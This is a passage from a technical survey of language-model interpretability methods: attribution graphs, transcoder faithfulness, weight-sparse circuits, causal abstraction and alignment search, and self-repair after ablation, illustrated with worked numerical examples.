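gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Finally, the analyst reads examples of text that activate each remaining feature, labels it, and groups similar features by hand into "supernodes".

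### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

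In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which activated a group of features that raised the score of "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which also led to "Austin". Alongside the two-step route through Texas, the graph had a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model produce words that weren't capitals.

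In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging the Texas features could have caused many different errors, so damage alone would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. Similar swaps also worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

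The test is less direct evidence of how much the Texas step contributes to the normal answer, because strong negative activations do more than remove a feature's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output, probably in part because the chosen features capture only some of the mechanism.

### How well the graphs match the original model

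Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. Completeness is the share of the inputs to its nodes that come from features or tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without reaching an error node. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from feature B, B gets 80 per cent from feature A, and A gets 80 per cent from a token, with the rest coming from error nodes. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

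Before pruning, the graph for one example prompt in the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning lowers these scores. On a prompt about an acronym, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness of 0.87.

High scores still don't show that the original model works the same way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. This is encouraging, but the test favours the graphs because it holds attention fixed, as they do, and direct effects between features then follow almost automatically from the encoder and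 decoder vectors. A more demanding test is whether the predicted effects that pass through several features also occur in the original model.

A local replacement model only partly reproduces how the original model responds to changes. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains.

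Training can also lead cross-layer transcoders to misrepresent long chains. Suppose the original model computes $B$ from $A$ and then $C$ from $B$. A transcoder could learn one feature for each step, or a single feature that detects $A$ and writes the outputs of both steps. The training penalty tends to favour the single feature because fewer features are active, but the resulting graph has no path from $B$ to $C$. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a small logical network with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output. The shortened Copenhagen chain may be a harmless case of this, or it may hide a real sequence of steps.

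### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes. In one unsuccessful case, Claude refused a request for malicious software that was written with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

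When attention is frozen, the graph also fails to show why the model attends to a particular word. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it takes the attention to that word as given. Path patching into the head's queries and keys can show why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

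*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it can be divided among pairs of features, one from each token. With 100 active features at each token, that gives 10,000 pairs per head. Many heads may also jointly move one piece of information, and then the explanation is still complicated.

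The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. Claude has features for declining to answer, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst has to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. Comparing the graph with one for an invented name, such as Michael Batkin, can reveal this.

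Finally, each graph covers one prompt. The encoder and decoder vectors give a connection strength between any two features that is the same for every prompt, but many of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference, and it arises because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. The connections were clearer when they looked only at features active on sums of two numbers below 100.

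### Developments in 2026

Attribution graphs have spread well beyond Anthropic, which released open tools for making them in May 2025. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library that trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight processors. The resulting graphs reached a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95. These scores depend on the model and the prompts, so they are useful mainly for comparisons within one study. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) replaced a fixed number of active features per layer with a new way of dividing them among layers, which raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902.

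How closely a replacement model reproduces the original model's outputs varies just as much. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only on the paper's own set of task prompts. In image classifiers, replacing only the late layers hardly affects performance, while replacing all layers noticeably reduces it, according to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026). When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator, the new images kept the overall composition but differed in textures and small objects.

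The most serious challenge concerns the features themselves. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers.

Features that were not neuron copies were much less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders twice on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting from different random values. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second transcoder, and about 7,600 of those were neuron copies. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. Many nodes in an attribution graph may therefore depend on the transcoder's random starting values, even if each node has a sensible label.

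Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons made worse replacement models than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski partly reversed this result by keeping only the most active neurons and training a simple linear correction to their output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, which strengthens the case Arora and colleagues made for neurons. But neurons were much worse at representing specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron was in almost none.

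### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network whose own parts are easy to interpret, so that no replacement model is needed. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

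To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep and mean-ablated the others. Each node was a small unit, such as one neuron or one number in an attention head's key, and each edge was a single nonzero weight. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall training loss.

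The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron as its value, which determines the mark the model produces at the last token. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit shows why the head attends to the opening mark.

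The circuit for closing nested lists passed a harder test by predicting a mistake. One head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that both the complete model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake.

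A February 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. The pruning method carries this risk, as edge pruning does, because both optimise the output directly. Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Still, the sparse weights themselves seem easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of single nonzero weights have an identifiable role, which is not true of ordinary models.

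Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the whole model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. GPT-2 small, by comparison, has 124 million weights. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

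A sparse model may help to explain an ordinary dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", simple functions that translate activations between each sparse model and an existing dense model at every layer. They then changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

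## Testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm

With circuit searches and attribution graphs, an analyst starts from the network and then works out what its parts do. The analyst can instead write an algorithm that would solve the task, then test whether the network's internal steps match it.

These tests are based on causal abstraction, which requires a high-level causal model and an alignment map. The causal model is the algorithm written as variables and equations, and the alignment map specifies which part of the network's activations represents each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable and intervening on the corresponding part of the network always give matching results. In the strictest common version, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines it, each variable has its own group of neurons, the groups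 don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

### Adding three numbers

A Stanford AI Lab blog post explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S1, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the third. The analyst suspects that a hidden unit called L3 holds S1.

On the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. If the algorithm runs on the first input but takes S1 from the second, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. The analyst then makes the same swap in the network by running it on [1, 3, 5] with L3's activation from [4, 5, 6]. This is an interchange intervention, with [1, 3, 5] as the base input and [4, 5, 6] as the source input. It works like activation patching, but the analyst can use the algorithm to predict exactly what the output should be.

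The hypothesis is wrong if the output is anything other than 14.

| What L3 actually holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| First + second | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| First number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| Second + third | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Sum of all three | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

An output of 12 refutes the hypothesis, but L3 could then hold either the first number or the sum of the second and third. The source [4, 5, 0] would distinguish these cases, because the output would be 12 in the first and 6 in the second. An output of 14 can be a coincidence. With the source [4, 5, 5], a unit that holds the sum of all three numbers would also produce 14. The hypothesis therefore has to hold for every pair of inputs, which is a million ordered pairs for single digits.

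Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that L3 may still contain traces of the third number, which don't count against the hypothesis as long as they have no effect on the output. The test is also more informative than an importance score, which might be high for L3 without showing which numbers L3 combines.

The main experiment used pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which a network had to label as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results in a tree. A network based on BERT got 88 per cent of the labels right and partly followed the tree. An older type of network got 46 per cent right and showed no sign of following the tree.

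### Interchange intervention accuracy

Large networks almost never match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the share of pairs that do match. For a variable $V$ of algorithm $A$ and a location $L$ in network $N$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ the base and $s$ the source. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. In practice, analysts use a random sample of pairs.

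A network can answer every question correctly and still fail this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small network that computes the "and" of two bits:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

Suppose a network takes two bits and outputs "true" when the sum of its two hidden units, $h_1 + h_2$, is greater than 1, which happens only when both bits are 1. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stands for the first bit and $h_2$ for the second. To test this, we run the network on (0, 1) but replace $h_1$ with its value from (1, 0). Both bits should now count as 1, so the algorithm outputs "true", but the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". The network outputs "true" on (1, 1) only because each unit gets an extra 0.05 from the other bit, which raises the sum to 1.05.

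For each unit, 13 of the 16 pairs match, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25 per cent. Such scores mean little without a baseline. Here, the algorithm's answer is "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always output "false" would score 75 per cent.

Geiger and Wu's team then trained the network to pass the test. In interchange intervention training, the network runs with a swapped activation and learns to produce the algorithm's output. After a single training step, all the pairs matched and the network still computed "and" correctly. In larger experiments on images, navigation commands and sentence pairs, networks trained this way followed the intended algorithm more closely and did better on systematically new inputs than networks trained with the alternatives. Because the method changes the model to fit the algorithm, it can't be used to explain an existing model.

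A network can be accurate on test data and still differ greatly from the intended algorithm. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes image classifiers that made no errors on held-out images but had learned to use colour, while the intended algorithm relied on shape. When a single variable changed, the classifiers disagreed with the intended algorithm half the time.

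### Distributed alignment search

The analyst still has to find where each variable is in the network. There are far too many groups of neurons to try them all, and a variable may lie along a direction that mixes several neurons rather than correspond to any group.

Suppose the adding network has two neurons that mix S1 with the third number, $z$:

$$n_1 = 0.6\,S1 - 0.8z, \qquad n_2 = 0.8\,S1 + 0.6z.$$

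The output is $-0.2n_1 + 1.4n_2$, which always equals $S1 + z$. The table shows what happens when an analyst swaps values from [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5].

| Swapped | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.6 | 6.2 | 9 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 8.56 |
| Neuron 2 | −1.6 | 10.8 | 15.44 |
| The direction (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 10.2 | 14 |

Swapping either neuron gives the wrong result, although the network follows the algorithm exactly. Swapping only the part of the activation that lies along (0.6, 0.8) gives 14.

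Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. It learns a rotation $R$ of the activation space, swaps the first few rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

$$h' = R^\top\big[(1 - M) \circ R h_b + M \circ R h_s\big].$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, $M$ is 1 for the swapped coordinates and 0 for the rest, and $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, to bring the network's output after each swap as close as possible to the algorithm's.

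The original method needs a separate search for each possible number of coordinates. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid these separate searches by learning the number too. They start with soft boundaries between the coordinates of different variables, so that some coordinates are partly swapped, and sharpen the boundaries during training.

This made it possible to study Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers asked it to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two given prices, and it was right 85 per cent of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly.

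| Algorithm's internal variables | Best accuracy under swaps | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper price? | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the prices | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of prices as one interval | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms clearly match the network better. They are compatible, because the first is the second with one variable left out. Wu and colleagues also report that the alignment held when they changed the inputs and the instructions.

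The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker, because the search could have missed them. It covered only 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers and could have got stuck on a poor rotation. A successful search could also be misleading, because the rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers and such a search can use pathways that are dormant in normal use. The section on unnatural states covers this problem.

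### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. An interchange intervention usually changes a variable's value and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing instead makes substitutions that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes these substitutions as behaviour-preserving.

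In the adding network, S1 is 4 on the input [1, 3, 5]. Causal scrubbing would replace L3's activation with its activation on another input for which S1 is 4, such as [2, 2, 7]. If L3 holds S1, the output is still 9. If L3 holds only the first number, the output becomes 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, and if it holds the sum of all three, the output becomes 11.

A unit with no effect on the output would pass this part of the test, whereas an interchange intervention would reveal the problem immediately. Causal scrubbing detects such a unit by also replacing the activations of every part of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs. If S1 is actually elsewhere in the network, this replacement destroys it and the answers become wrong. The final score is the share of the network's performance that remains after all the substitutions.

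Testing S1 on all pairs of inputs covers the first kind of substitution, because those pairs include the ones on which S1 is the same. It doesn't cover the second, because it makes no substitutions in the rest of the network. Causal scrubbing is therefore better at showing that a hypothesis is incomplete, and interchange interventions are better at showing that a variable has the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues include both in their general theory of causal abstraction.

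### How well the methods find known variables

The MIB benchmark, whose circuit scores appeared earlier, has a second track that tests methods for locating an algorithm's variables in a network. Mueller and colleagues wrote an algorithm for each task and scored methods by interchange intervention accuracy, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter there. For addition, one variable records whether to carry a one. There is no carry in 30 + 47, so putting its value for this variable into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

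The table gives accuracies in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. "Supervised alignment" refers to DAS. The next three methods learn which units to swap but don't change the units themselves.

| Method | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | A city's continent | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised alignment | 77 | 74 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 69 | 68 | 47 |
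| Selected principal components | 53 | 72 | 62 | 37 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 55 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation vector | 46 | 47 | 53 | 35 |

Supervised alignment did best overall, as one would expect, because it is the only method that builds its directions to fit the algorithm. But when the researchers looked only at the best layer, selecting neurons located the final answer token just as well.

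Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, and often did worse. "Neurons" here means positions in the residual stream, whereas Arora and colleagues studied the units inside MLP blocks, so this result doesn't bear directly on their claims.

No method found a convincing carry variable. The best layer in Llama reached 65 per cent, and Google's Gemma 2 performed at chance. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, which may explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that a rotation can't isolate.

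They also revisited the four S-inhibition heads of the indirect-object circuit, which carry a position signal and a name signal. The best division into whole heads assigned the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name signal to head 8.10. Directions within the heads separated the two signals better than any division into whole heads.

Only one team entered this track in the 2025 shared task. It added non-linear functions to DAS during training. In Llama, average accuracy for a city's country rose from 58 to 70 per cent, and for its language from 63 to 72. The simpler of the team's two methods, which adds only a tanh function, did about as well as the one with a small neural network. It did not improve on DAS for the carry variable, however, scoring 53 per cent against 54. Arad and colleagues, who organised the task, warn that a non-linear method may find features that aren't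 in the model.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

That warning comes from a theorem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
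2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activation leads to that output.
4. The network has enough neurons in the right order to give each variable its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The researchers prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly any token.

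The adding network shows roughly how the proof works. The analyst combines the coordinate for S1 from [4, 5, 6] with the other coordinates from [1, 3, 5]. No real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The other coordinates identify the base input, because every input produces different activations, and the swapped coordinate gives S1 = 9. The map can therefore translate the combination into an activation that makes the later layers output 14, even if the network itself never adds the first two numbers.

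Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. In one task, a small network had to decide whether the vectors in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, accuracy for the two most natural algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most flexible maps scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

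The other task was a version of the indirect-object task for Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the sentence has the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

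The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since they don't solve the task. In one respect, the results are more worrying than the theorem, because they show that ordinary training can find a misleading map. But one algorithm for the vector task, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from it, stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. So the claim that a map can be found for any algorithm holds if the maps are unlimited, but not yet for the maps that people can train.

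### Limiting the alignment map

One possible solution is to limit the map's complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can also learn a task by itself, and they never agreed on the right limit. The complexity a map needs is still informative. For example, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient as the Pythia model learned the task. An analyst can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores equally well there, the score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

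Another option is to assume that networks encode variables linearly and to allow only rotations. On Pythia, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do so when they repeat sequences. Linearity is therefore a sensible default, but an analyst who uses only linear maps can't discover that the assumption is wrong.

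Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Suppose the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The activations, gender first, are then (−2, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "The woman next to the counter".

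Suppose we now swap the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between the two directions. The difference between the two sentences' activations is (4, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding this to the first activation gives (0, 1), so the model follows "The man next to the counter" with "are", and gender seems to control the verb even though the gender neuron has no effect.

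In this example, an ordinary run would expose the error, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The error is harder to notice when the proposed algorithm also predicts the normal output. In two-digit addition, for instance, a map could combine a direction that only reflects whether there is a carry with another that raises the answer by ten, and the result would look like a carry variable. The paper reports that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such parasite features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

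The third remedy is to require the map to work on new inputs. When the Pythia experiment used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. The maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set isn't enough. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that a memorised table couldn't handle. This is the most practical remedy, and it rules out lookup tables but not parasite features, because a direction that separates "man" from "woman" may well separate "king" from "queen" too.

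It therefore makes sense to combine a simple map, an untrained network as a control, and new kinds of input. Even then, more than one algorithm may pass the test, as a later section discusses.

### Which interventions have to match

The strength of an abstraction depends on which interventions it has to match. In the adding network, swapping S1 alone doesn't test whether the third number has its own location. Interchange interventions also use only values that occur on real inputs, so they never test what happens when S1 takes a value that no real input produces, such as 100. The 2025 theorem concerns this restricted kind of abstraction.

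*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) puts the different definitions of abstraction into one mathematical framework. An abstraction specifies a set of questions about the algorithm, such as "what is the output if S1 is set to this value?", and pairs each with a matching question about the network. The basic rule is that translating the network's inputs and then answering the question about the algorithm must give the same result as answering the matching question about the network and then translating the answer. Different sets of questions give the different definitions that researchers use.

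Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter standard, in which each step of the algorithm must correspond to a particular part of the network. For the adding network, interventions on S1 would need to have the right effects on the output, and the part of the network that computes L3 would also have to add the first two numbers. They leave open how often real examples meet this standard.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement* takes a more practical approach. It starts with a fixed list of 64 candidate algorithms and uses interventions to eliminate those that fail. If the right algorithm is on the list, the remaining candidates are guaranteed to predict the network's output for a specified set of interventions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to do without a list. It proves that an existing causal discovery algorithm can recover a high-level model from the low-level variables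 if many of those variables have similar functions. Simulations with known answers support the proof, but the researchers could judge the result for a trained arithmetic network only by inspecting it.

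## When other components compensate for an ablation

An ablation can do much less damage than the component's contribution to the output would suggest, because other components compensate, an effect called self-repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) damaged ten attention heads that copy the right name in Pythia-410M by storing their weights at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the logit difference itself fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up the other 1.16, or 68 per cent of the loss.

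A component's direct contribution is what its output adds to the final score when everything after it stays fixed. If $D$ is the direct contribution lost and $H$ is the fall in the output, then

$$\text{repair} = D - H = R + B + N.$$

$R$ is release, which occurs when heads that normally lower the right name's score lower it less. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from release, 0.51 from other components and about 0.14 from normalisation.

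Repair can be negative. Ablating an S-inhibition head lowers the score by far more than the head's direct contribution, because the head adds little to the score directly and acts mainly through the name movers.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first case in the indirect-object circuit. They ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then repeated path patching in the ablated model and chose the eight heads with the largest direct effects as backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers in the intact model. They suspected dropout was responsible for the backups, because a model that loses random parts during training would benefit from spare components.

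In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensated for ablations even though it was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, a response they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, lowered it less after an ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the token's score.

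*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains the second kind of response for head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. The head attends to words in the prompt that the model is about to repeat, and lowers their scores. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love". Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses "Mary" less. The two negative name movers accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair on the indirect-object task.

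The backup heads, by contrast, had no large negative contribution before the ablation. They attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, so ablating the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

These studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. They found repair in the later layers of every model family they tried. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the output improved after the ablation.

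Part of the repair came from normalisation. The last step before the logits divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation has restored 0.29 although no other component has changed its output.

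Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution to a single token's score, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. With a logit difference of 3.5 in the same example, normalisation would restore only 0.06, because it scales up both names' scores. This may be one reason why normalisation matters less in studies that compare two answers.

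Rushing and Nanda also traced repair to neurons that oppose earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the repair is 0.7. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10 per cent of the head's contribution in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. The researchers concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

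They suggested a reason for some of this compensation. Each layer may correct the errors that remain in the residual stream's draft of the answer, so a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads started copying names. But other components didn't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads, so the explanation can't apply to every component.

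### Do components take over, or stop opposing?

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that repair does have a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component, and the ablation only releases them.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Instead of deleting the core's signal, the researchers varied it along a scale:

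$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the average of the neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the ordinary activation, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the partner's activation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the mean is 2. For the true statement, $a = 2 + \lambda$, where the dose $\lambda$ is ordinarily 1. Replacing the activation with the mean gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which goes well past the false statement's value and pushes the model towards "false". For the false statement, $a = 2 - \lambda$, so replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of 2, twice the ordinary signal. Zero ablation therefore doesn't just remove the neuron's information.

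At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit (a neuron or a direction) contributed to the right verdict. They did this by replacing the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose there. The contribution roughly followed

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0 and $\gamma$ is its response to the core. They call a unit with negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with positive $\gamma$ a relay. For one neuron in Gemma 2 on true statements, "own" was −0.33 and $\gamma$ was −0.73. The formula gives a contribution of −1.06 at the ordinary dose, −0.33 at 0 and 0.40 at −1. A study that compared only the first two doses would report 0.73 of repair, although the neuron follows the same rule throughout.

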